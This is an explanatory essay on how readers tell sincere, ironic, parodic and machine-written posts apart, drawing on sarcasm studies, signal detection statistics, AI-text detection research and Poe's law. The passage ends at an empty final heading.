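# Telling sincere, ironic and machine-written posts apart online

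## What exactly is a reader asked to judge?

A post on social media reaches its readers without a voice or a face, and often without a real name. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves whether the writer means the words and whether a person wrote them. Linguists and psychologists have studied for decades how people recognise irony. Doubt about whether a person wrote a text at all became an everyday matter only after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An invented post shows both problems:

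> The airline cancelled my flight and I spent the night on the airport floor. Best thing that happened to me all year. Growth starts where comfort ends.

Someone who likes motivational writing might post this in earnest, and someone who is sick of it might post the same sentences to make fun of it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, would write something very similar if a user asked for an inspiring post about a cancelled flight. The wording alone doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

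### Intent and authorship

A machine-written post can be sincere or joking, since a model can supply the words for either. Intent is about whether the poster means the words, and authorship is about where the wording came from. Combining the two gives four cases.

| | A person chose the words | A language model produced the words |
|---|---|---|
| The poster means it | A stranded traveller types out a lesson she believes she learned | The traveller gives a chatbot the facts, asks for an uplifting post, agrees with the result and publishes it |
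| The poster does not mean it | A comedian types a send-up of motivational posts | The comedian asks a chatbot for a send-up and publishes the funniest attempt |

A reader who notices stock phrases and concludes that nobody means the post is treating a clue about authorship as evidence of intent. The traveller in the top right-hand cell means the post just as much as someone who buys a greeting card means the message printed in it.

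Some posts fit the table badly. If an automated account publishes text that no person has read, only the people who set up the account can have meant anything, and they may have had only a general purpose, such as selling something, without meaning any particular sentence. Lies fit badly too. A traveller who invented the whole night at the airport to win sympathy does not believe her own post, but she isn't joking either, because she wants readers to believe it.

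The two judgements also call for different evidence. A reader can ask the poster what she meant, and she is normally the best authority on that. Asking helps less with authorship, since a model can also write the reply. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, compares judging a finished text with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to tell machine from human. The interrogator can base each question on the last answer, whereas the reader of a finished essay has to infer its source from a fixed text. Schnell also separates three tasks that people tend to confuse: classifying a text as closer to machine or human prose, tracing it to its actual source, and vouching for how it was written, for example that a named student wrote it unaided in an exam room. A reader who says that the airport post "sounds like ChatGPT"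 has only classified it.

### Irony, sarcasm, satire and parody

In verbal irony, a writer says something without meaning it literally and intends the reader to see this. It differs from situational irony, which is a property of events, as when a rescuer finds that the person he saved from drowning is his worst enemy. In an example from Skalicky's *Verbal Irony Processing*, a stranger in a cinema is tapping at a bright phone in the next row, and a friend leans over and whispers how much she loves it when people turn off their phones during a film.

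The example also shows why the school definition of irony, saying the opposite of what you mean, does not work. The friend does love it when people turn off their phones. Her remark is ironic because it clashes with the scene around her. Giora and Attardo, in *Irony*, make the same point with the remark that a man "has made such a good job of discrediting himself", which nobody would take to mean that he did it badly. Theorists have proposed several other definitions. In one, the ironist echoes a belief or norm while showing disapproval, and in another, she pretends to be a naive person who would say such a thing in earnest. All of them require a mismatch between the words and something else the audience knows. Listeners in the cinema can see the phone, but the reader of a post may have nothing to compare the words with.

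Sarcasm is verbal irony aimed at a target, usually as criticism or mockery. The Columbia Journalism Review gives two examples of remarks made in a slow queue. "My, how time flies" is ironic, while "I guess they've got Einstein working up there", said by a customer who has noticed that the cashier cannot count change, is sarcastic. Irony can also be kind, as when somebody introduces Shakespeare as a little-known writer from Stratford-upon-Avon. The boundary is not firm in ordinary speech. Giora and Attardo report that young Americans now use "sarcasm" for irony in general, so a study that asks them whether a post is sarcastic may well get answers about any kind of irony.

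Satire criticises through exaggeration and humour. The standard example is *A Modest Proposal* (1729), in which Jonathan Swift recommended that the poor sell their children as food for the rich. Kreuz, in *What Irony Is Not*, thinks the idea was so extreme that hardly anyone could have taken it seriously, while Giora and Attardo cite the pamphlet as an example of unmarked written irony that readers took at face value. Since specialists disagree about whether Swift's readers recognised the irony, it may also be hard to judge whether a stranger's short post is ironic.

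Parody imitates the style of what it mocks. *The Daily Show* borrows the desk, the correspondents and the interviews of a network news programme. Kreuz points out that a parody works only if the audience recognises the original. Someone who had never seen a motivational post would miss the parody in the airport example and see only a puzzling report about sleeping on a floor. Parody and satire often occur together, and both risk being mistaken for sincerity. According to Poe's law, some readers will take a parody of extreme views as sincere unless the writer clearly signals the intent.

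Writers can reduce that risk by adding a tone marker, such as a winking face, an emoji or "/s", to show how they mean the text. Many leave it out, and the reader's impression can then differ from what the author intended. Researchers therefore distinguish intended sarcasm, which the author meant, from perceived sarcasm, which a reader judges to be sarcastic.

### How much of the text a machine wrote

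A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In their example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" gets 44% and "the" gets 33%. The program picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The cycle starts from the user's request, or prompt, and because chance enters at every step, the same prompt can produce a different post each time. The model learns to predict from an enormous body of text, and further training then makes it follow instructions, favour the answers people prefer and reason through problems in several steps. A model that produces one word at a time may still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large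 language model* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model completed a rhymed couplet. The researchers found the rhyme word "rabbit" active inside the model before it began the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

People often give a model text they have written themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of conversations with the chatbot. According to a summary by the United Nations University, two-thirds of the writing requests asked it to edit, critique or translate text that the user supplied. The stranded traveller could have asked for the whole post in one line, pasted in a rough draft and asked for something punchier, written the post in Portuguese and asked for a translation, or asked only for spelling corrections. A model would have been involved in every case, but most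 people would hesitate to call the spell-checked version machine-written.

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as machine-written text. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, collected definitions from the literature ("LLM" stands for large language model) and found them broad and inconsistent. One covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include text whose spelling a machine had corrected. It is clearer to call text "machine-written" when a language model produced the wording, and "AI-altered" when a person drafted it and a model then rewrote or extended it. Translation is still hard to classify, because the model chooses every word but the meaning comes from a person. *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) puts translated text in its own class because its use is often harmless, yet detection software may flag it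 as generated.

Other recent work grades how much a machine contributed to a text. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four levels, from purely human text to text that a model produced from only a topic or a direction. *MixDetect* (2026) treats this as a measurement problem and looks for the edited words inside a text.

Knowing how much of a text a machine wrote still leaves out who did what. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) separate a text's creator, who supplies its content and logical order, from its editor, who controls the phrasing. A human draft that a model has polished and a model's draft that a person has reworked to escape detection are both mixtures, but academic rules often allow the first without disclosure and forbid the second. Li and colleagues also found traces of the creator in a text's structure.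 They counted how often texts used relations such as elaboration, cause or attribution between their parts, and compared the resulting profiles on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Human originals and their polished versions scored 0.92 on average, against 0.84 for human originals and fully generated texts. Those texts included news articles and essays, whereas a three-sentence post has very little structure to compare.

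A small demonstration by Geng and Poibeau suggests that surface wording is a poor guide to how much of a text a machine wrote. They took the opening paragraph of Turing's 1950 paper, had five models polish or rewrite it under four slightly different instructions, and ran the results through a detection program. In one configuration, the program gave Turing's own paragraph a 33% score for machine generation. The twenty reworked versions scored from 19% to 79%, and ten of them scored lower than the original. The test covered only one detector and one very famous paragraph, but the detector's score did not track how much a model had done.

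### Counting right and wrong judgements

To measure how well people detect machine-written posts, researchers show them posts of known origin and record their answers. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would produce, which is 50% for random guesses between two answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people judging whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, separately reports two rates that accuracy combines. The hit rate is the share of machine-written items that readers correctly identify, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human items that they wrongly call machine-written. The same measures work for sarcasm, with sarcastic posts as the targets and the author's own word usually determining the correct answer.

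Suppose a reader goes through 1,000 posts, of which 100 are machine-written. She catches 70 of the 100 and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 human posts. (The figures are invented.) Her hit rate is 70% and her false-alarm rate is 20%. She is right about 70 machine posts and 720 human ones, so her accuracy is 79%, lower than the 90% she would get by answering "human" every time. Of the 250 posts she flags, only 70, or 28%, are machine-written.

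The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of all posts that really are machine-written. Hit and false-alarm rates do not depend on it, as *Represented but misread* (2026) notes, because each is calculated within one class of text. The proportion of accusations that are correct depends on it heavily. Here is the same reader, with the same two rates, let loose on three different collections of 1,000 posts:

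| Machine-written posts | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are correct | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 198 | 3% | 80% | 99% |
| 100 | 70 | 180 | 28% | 79% | 90% |
| 500 | 350 | 100 | 78% | 75% | 50% |

Moving down the table, her accuracy falls slightly, but a much larger share of her accusations are correct. The effect remains even with much better detection. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. About 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of the essays come from AI, and 95% are correct when half do.

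A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence separately from the base rate. It is the number of times more often a sign appears in one kind of text than in the other. This reader suspects 70% of machine posts and 20% of human posts, a ratio of 3.5. With 100 machine posts and 900 human ones, the odds that a post is machine-written are 1 to 9 before she reads it. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 3.5 to 9 for a post she suspects, which matches the 70 machine posts and 180 human posts she would suspect in total. Any single clue, such as a stock phrase or a joke, shifts the odds in the same way, so the final odds also depend on the starting odds.

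A reader can raise her hit rate just by flagging more posts, so researchers also want to separate skill from readiness to flag. They do this with signal detection theory, which converts each rate into a z-score, a position on the standard bell curve. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate). For this reader that is 0.52 − (−0.84), or about 1.37. Someone who flags the same share of machine and human posts has a d′ of zero, whether that share is 50% or 90%.

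There is also a limit to how accurate any judge can be. Schnell considers a perfect judge who knows exactly how likely people and models are to produce every possible text. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when people and models produce the same texts equally often to 1 when they never produce the same text. At a TV of 0.6, even the perfect judge errs on one text in five. A longer text may contain more evidence and so raise the limit on accuracy. The airport post is short, and either a person or a model could easily have written it.

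All of these figures depend on what the researchers counted as machine-written. Suppose that 60 of the 180 human posts the reader wrongly flagged were drafts that people wrote and then had a model polish. If the definition includes AI-altered text, the same answers now include 60 more correct flags, and the share of her flags that are correct rises from 28% to 52%.

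## How do readers recognise sarcasm in writing, and how often are they right?

Unless a sarcastic post has a tone marker, readers have to infer the sarcasm, usually from something in the post that doesn't fit.

### From literal words to ironic intent

Readers can sometimes recognise sarcasm because the words don't fit the facts. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked people to supply their own tweets and explain the sarcastic ones. One contributor had written that the five thousand a gambler had just made "will do him for a while". The gambler had cashed in early on a bet that would have won him 295,000. Readers who didn't know that would take the tweet as a comment on a decent win rather than a joke about a painful loss.

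In other cases the words clash with the author's views. Another contributor suggested that a video might be fake, since "theyve been faking the moon landings for years". Looking up the moon landings doesn't show whether the comment is sarcastic, because some people sincerely believe they were faked. A reader has to know, or guess, that this author isn't one of them.

The words can also clash with the situation. *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (Oprea and Magdy, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who finds an overbaked cake that Bob has forgotten in the oven and tells him "Brilliant job!" People normally praise a job because they have some reason to think well of it, but Alice has good reason to think the opposite, and she knows that Bob can see the cake too.

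A mismatch can also arise because the author is mistaken, is lying, is using a metaphor, or holds an opinion the reader finds absurd. So the reader looks for another meaning that would explain why somebody wrote those words there, usually a complaint or a criticism. It can also be a compliment. *Sarcasm and emoticons* (Filik, Țurcan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of somebody saying "You're such a terrible tennis player!" to a friend who claimed she couldn't play and then won an important competition. Finally, the reader has to decide that the author meant the mismatch to be noticed, which rules out a lie.

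These steps set out the logic of the inference, but someone who knows the author well may recognise the joke at once, without noticing that she inferred anything. A stranger may complete only some of the steps. In the post about the cancelled flight, the mismatch is easy to find, but a reader who knows nothing else about the traveller can't tell whether the post is a joke or an earnest lesson.

### Grice, Sperber and Wilson, and Clark and Gerrig

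Theorists disagree about what the reader finds in this search. To compare their accounts on a single sentence, suppose the traveller was joking when she wrote "Best thing that happened to me all year".

The philosopher Paul Grice thought that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, one of which is not to say what they believe to be false. A sarcastic speaker flouts this maxim, breaking it so openly that the listener can't put it down to carelessness or deceit and looks instead for something true she could be trying to convey. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way a conversational implicature. On his account, the traveller says that the night was the best thing all year and implicates that it was dreadful.

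Oprea and Magdy, who review the main theories, point out that flouting is neither necessary nor sufficient for sarcasm. A sarcastic remark can be literally true, like the whispered one about phones in the cinema, and someone who calls a lawyer a shark says something plainly false without being sarcastic.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson raised a different objection. If the traveller wanted to tell readers that she had a dreadful night, they could get this message only by recognising the sarcasm, which would require already knowing what she thought of the night. The remark would then tell them nothing new. Sperber and Wilson concluded that an ironic remark expresses an attitude to a thought that the speaker mentions without endorsing, which they called echoic mention. The traveller might be echoing her own earlier hope of a pleasant trip, or the motivational writer's creed that hardship does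 people good, to convey that the thought looks ridiculous from an airport floor. A person can also echo a thought approvingly, so Roger Kreuz and Sam Glucksberg later added that an ironic echo must remind the listener of a failed expectation or a broken social norm.

Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argue that an ironist pretends to be someone with poor judgement talking to an uninitiated audience that would take every word literally. The traveller, for example, pretends to be someone who posts motivational messages to adoring followers. Her real readers are supposed to see through the pretence and share her low opinion of the character, the followers and the whole scene. One weakness of this account is that parody is also a pretence but need not be sarcastic.

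On Grice's account, the reader mainly needs to know what the night was like. On the other two, the reader also has to recognise whose thought the traveller is echoing or which character the traveller is playing. All three require the reader to share some knowledge with the writer. Following the psychologist Penny Pexman, Oprea and Magdy derive from this the testable prediction that people should understand sarcasm better when it comes from somebody with a background like their own.

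### What gets lost in e-mail

In speech, tone of voice can supply some of the missing knowledge. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, tested how well people communicate without it and whether they realise how much they lose. In the first study, 12 students e-mailed each other about a series of topics, sometimes seriously and sometimes sarcastically. They expected their readers to decode the tone correctly for 97% of the topics, but the readers did so for 84%. The second study compared e-mail with voice, using data from 29 pairs. People who heard the statements decoded nearly three-quarters of them correctly, while those who read them in an e-mail did little better than chance.

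These e-mail results differ widely, most likely because the writers had different amounts of freedom. A student who is given only a topic can choose her own words and exaggerate until the sarcasm is hard to miss. Someone who is given a statement that would suit either tone can show which one she means with her voice, but not in an e-mail. The 84% is also a rough figure, since it comes from only 12 students. If the writers' freedom does explain the gap, readers do well when the writer has put clues in the wording and fail almost completely when the wording is neutral, and an ordinary post could fall anywhere in between.

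Kruger and colleagues attribute the writers' overconfidence to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. A person who types a sarcastic sentence "hears" it in a sarcastic tone and finds it hard to imagine the same words without that tone. In one test of this idea, participants e-mailed five jokes to another participant, rated how funny they found each one, and predicted how funny the recipient would find it. They greatly overestimated the recipient's amusement. If writers overrate their clarity in this way, many will leave out tone markers because they see no need for them.

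Twenty years later, Pollmann and Roos (2025), in *I get u*, were much more optimistic about everyday messages. They asked people to find a real text message in which a friend had answered an invitation, or a real e-mail from somebody at work or school. On a scale from 1 to 9, receivers rated how positive or negative the message seemed, and senders rated how they had meant it. Among 171 pairs of texters, the intended rating averaged 7.39 and the perceived rating 7.25. Among 61 pairs of e-mailers, the averages were 6.92 and 7.07. In both studies, they could rule out an average difference of more than half a point, and they found no sign that receivers read messages more negatively than senders intended.

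Matching averages can still hide disagreement about particular messages, because messages read too warmly cancel out messages read too coldly. The correlation between senders' and receivers' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was only .33 for texts and .38 for e-mails. The gap between the two ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for texts, calculated from the published figures. The correlations were low partly because nearly all the messages were friendly, which left little variation to agree about. The sample may also lean towards messages that went well. Each receiver had to pick the message and then ask its sender to fill in a survey, so someone who had quarrelled with a friend over a text would probably have picked another one.

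The two lines of research can both be right, since they measured different things. Pollmann and Roos asked whether a message was positive or negative, which is easy to judge in a cheerful "yes, see you there". Their pairs also knew each other, although that may matter less than expected. Pollmann and Roos cite several studies, including the e-mail experiments, in which friends believed they communicated more accurately than strangers but did not. Sarcasm is harder to recognise because the literal words suggest a different tone from the one intended. Pollmann and Roos also describe a collection of 295 text exchanges that people had reported as misunderstandings, 18% of which involved humour or sarcasm that the other person had missed.

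### Intended and perceived sarcasm

To measure how often readers recognise sarcasm in real posts, researchers need to know what the writers meant. Many have inferred this from hashtags such as #sarcasm, which miss untagged sarcasm, or from votes by outside readers, which measure only whether a tweet is perceived as sarcastic.

For the *iSarcasm* collection, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones that they had posted. Each contributor had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing plainly. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, which stopped people from inventing them for the payment, and a linguist removed those whose explanations made no sense. This left 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones. The researchers then showed some of the tweets to outside readers, three per tweet,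 and took the majority vote on whether each was sarcastic.

| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant it sarcastically | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The readers caught 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, a hit rate of 70%, and wrongly flagged 50 of the 372 others, a false-alarm rate of 13%. They could clearly tell the two kinds apart (d′ is about 1.6), and they did much better than the sarcasm-detection software of the time. But 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not. Their overall accuracy was 83%, only slightly better than the 81% they would have scored by labelling every tweet as not sarcastic.

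A smaller share of "sarcastic" verdicts would probably be correct on an ordinary feed, where sarcasm is likely to be rarer than the one tweet in four that the researchers asked for. These readers were about 5.2 times as likely to call a tweet sarcastic when it was sarcastic as when it wasn't. Filik and colleagues describe a study of students' e-mails to friends in which irony occurred in about 7.4% of cases. If posts contained sarcasm at that rate and readers judged them as they judged the tweets, only about 29% of their "sarcastic" verdicts would be correct. The real figure will vary a great deal from one forum to another.

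Readers also disagree with one another. In the *iSarcasm* study, Oprea and Magdy chose readers of the same gender and country to limit disagreement, but agreement between pairs of readers was still between 0.36 and 0.39, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *Evidence for Diverse Forms of Sarcasm*, D'Arcey (2020) found agreement of 0.17 to 0.32 on a comparable scale when paid readers judged posts from online debates. He also reports that people agreed very poorly about which remarks in spontaneous laboratory conversations were sarcastic. Although writing removes some useful clues, restoring them would not make sarcasm easy to identify.

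Intended and perceived sarcasm may depend on different things. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) describes a program that predicted whether a tweet was sarcastic using only the writer's earlier tweets. It was scored by F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sarcastic tweets the program caught with the share of its flags that were correct. The program scored 0.92 when writers' own hashtags determined which tweets counted as sarcastic, but only 0.48 on a different and much smaller collection labelled by outside readers' votes. Some people are habitually sarcastic, or at least habitually tag their tweets as sarcastic, and their past posts show it. Outside readers had no access to those posts, so they relied on other cues.

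The researchers then replaced the readers' votes in the small collection with the authors' hashtags, and the score rose to 0.80. Much of that rise comes from the high share of tweets with a sarcasm hashtag. They made up more than half the collection, so a program that called every tweet sarcastic would have scored about 0.73. The 0.92 is better evidence, since the same approach would have scored only about 0.72 there.

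### Age, native language and context

If sarcasm depends on shared knowledge, some readers should recognise it better than others. In their 2020 study, Oprea and Magdy took 30 sarcastic tweets from British women aged 25 to 34 and 30 from American men of the same age, along with non-sarcastic tweets by the same people. Some of the readers who judged the tweets matched the writers in age, gender, country and native language, while others differed in one or more of these respects. Some readers saw only the text. Others had to follow a link to Twitter, where they could look at the surrounding tweets and the writer's profile, and they spent about seven minutes longer on the task.

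The results for the British women's tweets show where readers went wrong:

| Readers | Hit rate, text only | "Sarcastic" verdicts that were correct, text only | Hit rate, with context | "Sarcastic" verdicts that were correct, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British women, 25–34 | 63% | 65% | 72% | 58% |
| British women over 45 | 63% | 48% | 63% | 47% |
| Women, 25–34, fluent but not native in English | 62% | 49% | 72% | 50% |
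| American men over 45 | 62% | 46% | 74% | 50% |

When readers had only the text to go on, every group caught just over six in ten of the sarcastic tweets. But the older British women and the non-native speakers saw sarcasm in many more sincere tweets than the young British women, who were the writers' peers. The young women made about one false alarm for every two correct verdicts, while the other two groups made roughly one for every correct verdict. A reader who doesn't know how people of a certain age or nationality normally talk may find their ordinary remarks odd and mistake the oddness for irony.

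Country made no significant difference by itself. Young American women judged the British women's tweets almost as well as young British women did. The American men's tweets were harder to judge, even for American men of the same age, who caught 51% of the sarcastic ones and were right only 46% of the time when they called a tweet sarcastic. The readers' age didn't matter for these tweets, but non-native speakers again made more false alarms. Young American women caught 63% of the men's sarcasm, more than the men's peers did, but this may be a fluke, because the researchers made dozens of comparisons and a few will look significant by luck. Luck is much less likely to explain the extra false alarms that older readers and non-native speakers made on the British women's tweets.

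Context helped less than the theories suggest. When matching readers could look around on Twitter, they caught 72% of the British women's sarcasm instead of 63%, but they also mistook more sincere tweets for sarcasm, so they did no better overall. Outsiders gained more. Once they could see the author's profile and other tweets, the gap between native and non-native speakers was no longer statistically significant, although age still made a difference for the British women's tweets. For the American men's tweets, none of the differences between groups remained significant, but no group did well. Reading a stranger's timeline for a few minutes seems to replace some of what a peer already knows, but the reader still won't learn that the gambler could have won 295,000 unless someone mentioned it nearby.

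### What tone markers do

Writers can make up for missing context with a marker such as an emoticon. Filik and colleagues summarise early experiments on emoticons, which gave conflicting results. In one, participants associated a winking face with sarcasm 85% of the time, but they did not find a positive message with a wink significantly more sarcastic than the same message with a smile, a sad face or no emoticon. Another team found that the wink did make messages seem more sarcastic.

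Filik and colleagues suspected that whether emoticons and punctuation help readers recognise sarcasm depends on context, and ran two experiments. In the first, 144 students read short scenarios that made the meaning clear. In one, Tanya notices that Jenny has put on a lot of weight and texts her, "I see the diet is going well". The messages ended in a winking face, a face with its tongue out, an ellipsis, an exclamation mark or nothing. The students rated how ironic each message was from 1 to 8. Sarcastic criticism scored about 7 with or without the wink, so the wink didn't make a difference when readers had already recognised the sarcasm. It did affect sincere messages. Literal criticism ("I see the diet is going badly") scored 1.9 without a wink and 2.7 with one, still near the bottom of the scale.

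In the second experiment, the context no longer showed whether a remark was praise or mockery. Another 48 students read exchanges in which one person asks how a presentation went, the other has no idea, and the first replies, "I thought it was so interesting". On a 7-point scale of sarcasm, the fitted averages for such positive remarks were about 2 when the message ended in a full stop, 4 when it ended in an ellipsis and 5 when it ended in a wink. So a wink matters most when the context leaves both readings open, as it usually does for someone reading a stranger's post. The experiment shows that a wink makes readers suspect sarcasm, but because the messages were invented, it can't show whether those suspicions are correct.

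The students in the first experiment also thought that a criticism would hurt less with a wink or a tongue-out face after it, whether the criticism was sarcastic or sincere. So "that was a terrible idea ;-)" may be a joke, or it may be a real complaint that the writer wanted to soften.

Some markers of sarcasm look less deliberate than an emoticon. D'Arcey studied "um" and "uh" in online debates. A speaker says "um" to ask the listener to wait, but the reader of a forum post isn't waiting, so the writer must have typed it for another reason. In earlier work with the same collection of debates and procedure, readers judged 12% of posts to be sarcastic. The figure was about two-thirds for posts with "uh" in the middle, nearly 60% for those with "um", and a little over 40% for those with an ellipsis or with quotation marks around a single word. These are again readers' impressions, and nobody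 asked the debaters what they meant. The posts may also have differed in other ways, since someone who types "um" in the middle of an argument is probably already in a mocking mood.

Muthu Kumar and Jaidka (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined many such cues together: emoji, capital letters, stretched words ("soooo"), repeated punctuation, and written-out gestures and noises such as "\*hugs\*" or "ugh". They used posts from Vent, a site where users tag each post with the emotion they feel. In the experiment, 513 people read literal and sarcastic posts, with and without these cues, and tried to pick the writer's emotion. When the cues were present, readers correctly identified 1.32 more emotions out of eight literal posts and 0.92 more out of eight sarcastic posts. Readers were also much more likely to answer "uncertain" for sarcastic posts, and the cues did not reduce this uncertainty.

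A second analysis, which accounted for differences between posts and readers, led Muthu Kumar and Jaidka to the stronger conclusion that the cues hinder readers when a post is sarcastic. The evidence for this is thin. The key figure compares sarcastic posts that had cues with literal posts that had none, so it mixes the effect of the cues with the difficulty of sarcasm itself. The estimate for sarcastic posts without cues could separate the two, but it is too imprecise to be of much use. The safer reading is that the cues help less when a post is sarcastic. Because the task was to name an emotion, a reader could also recognise that a post was sarcastic and still pick anger where the writer had tagged sadness. The sarcasm labels themselves came from a language model and two researchers, with no input from the people who wrote the posts.

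Group discussions with 25 other participants suggest why the same cues can mislead. When an emoji, a capitalised word and the content all suggested the same emotion, people felt sure of it. When a post had more cues than seemed natural, some began to suspect irony, but they disagreed about how many was too many. One participant saw intense feeling in a post that thanked a delivery company in capitals and a string of emoji. Another objected: "I'd use that many emojis mostly if I were being sarcastic lol". Participants also drew conclusions from missing cues, such as that a post without capitals or exclamation marks couldn't be angry. When unsure, they tended to choose a darker reading than the author's own tag supported.

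An explicit tag such as "/s" prevents most misreadings by stating the writer's intention. The evidence for how much it helps is indirect and comes from Twitter hashtags used for the same purpose. In one collection, researchers removed #sarcasm and #sarcastic from tweets and asked readers to judge what remained. Oprea and Magdy retrieved 831 of these tweets and found that readers had judged only 345 of them, or 42%, to be sarcastic. A few of the tweets may have been about sarcasm rather than sarcastic themselves ("#sarcasm annoys me!"). Even so, the sarcasm must often have been hard to recognise from the words alone. The 42% is also well below the 70% that readers achieved on the *iSarcasm* tweets, perhaps because people add a tag when they sense that the joke won't work without one.

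Most writers don't tag their sarcasm. None of the tweets in the *iSarcasm* collection contained #sarcasm, #sarcastic or the other usual hashtags, although 777 of their authors had meant to be sarcastic. Overconfidence may be part of the reason, but D'Arcey suggests another, which is that sarcasm brings people together because it is ambiguous. A friend who gets the joke shows that she sees the world in a similar way. A tag explains the joke to everybody, so getting it no longer shows this. A writer who leaves the tag off may accept that some strangers will take her literally, since she is writing for her friends.

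## Can parody be told from sincere extreme opinion?

### A weak law and a strong one

Poe's law began in August 2005 on Christian Forums, a website where users were arguing about creationism. One of them had put a winking face in a comment, and another remarked that people might otherwise have thought he was serious. A user called Nathan Poe then wrote that without "a winking smiley or other blatant display of humor", someone would mistake any parody of a creationist for the real thing. Other people have since extended his law to extreme views of every kind. A user of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, had already warned in 1983 that people would take unmarked satire seriously however obvious it seemed to its author.

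Poe claimed only that someone will mistake the parody for sincere opinion. People often cite Poe's law as if readers in general couldn't tell parody from sincere extremism, which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence.

The weak form of Poe's law requires only that a few readers be fooled, and in a large audience a few almost always will be. If one reader in a thousand misses the joke, a parody that reaches 100,000 people will fool a hundred. *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, by the philosopher Scott Aikin (2012), describes the website of Landover Baptist, an invented church whose headlines include "New Evidence Suggests Noah's Sons Rode Flying Dinosaurs". In most of the letters on the site, readers scold its owners for misreading the Bible or for hypocrisy, even though the site linked to a shop selling atheist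 T-shirts. But the owners choose which letters to publish, and letters from people who got the joke would spoil it, so the collection can't show how common the mistake is.

To test the strong form, researchers would have to collect unmarked parodies and equally extreme sincere posts on the same subjects, hide who wrote them, and ask readers to sort them. If the strong form is right, readers will label the sincere posts "parody" about as often as the real parodies, so d′ will be near zero.

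Aikin also describes the claim that for every web page parodying religious extremism, there is at least one sincere page just as extreme. Landover's pastor sees no point in worrying about global warming when God is about to turn the planet into a fireball. John Shimkus, a Republican congressman, sincerely dismissed global warming, citing a passage in Genesis. Aikin derives the strong form of the law from this claim. If every parody has an equally extreme sincere counterpart, a page's content gives the reader no reason to think it is parody rather than sincere, or the reverse. He sets out these versions to clarify what people mean by the law, and doesn't argue that any of them is true.

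The derivation doesn't account for how common sincere twins are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 parody pages and one sincere page say that Noah's sons rode flying dinosaurs. The parodies have a sincere twin, but a reader who calls every such page a parody will be right 50 times out of 51. Extreme content stops helping readers tell the two apart only when it appears about as often in sincere pages as in parodies.

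### What happens when people invoke the law

Aikin is mainly interested in how believing in Poe's Law affects arguments. On a guitar forum, a creationist posted a long defence of his views, and a critic replied by "calling Poe's Law" on him, meaning that nobody could be that stupid without trying. This kind of reply treats the other person as either a fool or a fake. The critic has made no argument for him to answer, so he has to defend his competence and sincerity instead, usually in front of an audience that is laughing at him.

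Belief in Poe's law also makes it harder to recognize a straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's view that is easier to attack than the real one. Someone who thinks every caricature, however stupid, matches a real opponent will never feel that a caricature is unfair. She may also start to notice extremists everywhere and overlook the moderates, or decide that the moderates are hiding what they really think. Even a reasonable concession from the other side then looks like a trick.

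Aikin connects these habits to group polarisation, the tendency of people who talk only with like-minded people to become more extreme. They hear fewer opposing arguments, and he adds that the good ones disappear first. The bad ones keep circulating because they are fun to mock, so members of the group can believe they are still hearing both sides.

His examples come from both camps. In the video "Beware the Believers", cartoon versions of Richard Dawkins and other well-known atheists rap about how much smarter scientists are than everyone else. Some commenters on an atheist's blog praised it as a statement of their own views. The video was publicity for a film promoting intelligent design, and a Christian blogger took their mistake as proof that atheists had become indistinguishable from their parodies.

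The argument is plausible, but Aikin supports it with anecdotes and calls his own sampling unsystematic. He didn't measure whether anyone's views hardened after such an accusation. People who already despise the other side are presumably quicker to make these accusations, so polarisation may cause the accusations at least as much as it results from them. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing people the same debate with and without the accusation, then asking what they think of each side.

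Aikin proposes three rules for people who argue. They should learn what the other side thinks from its best-informed and most authoritative members, and ask themselves honestly whether parodies of their own views are accurate. If even the other side's best advocates seem to fail, they should try to construct a better case for them. He also considers a reply in the spirit of the philosopher Richard Rorty, that some uncertainty about who is serious is acceptable because mockery moves people when argument doesn't. Aikin answers that irony mostly serves to dismiss opponents, and that it undermines the ironist's own commitments as well as those of the opponents.

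### Beliefs that began as satire

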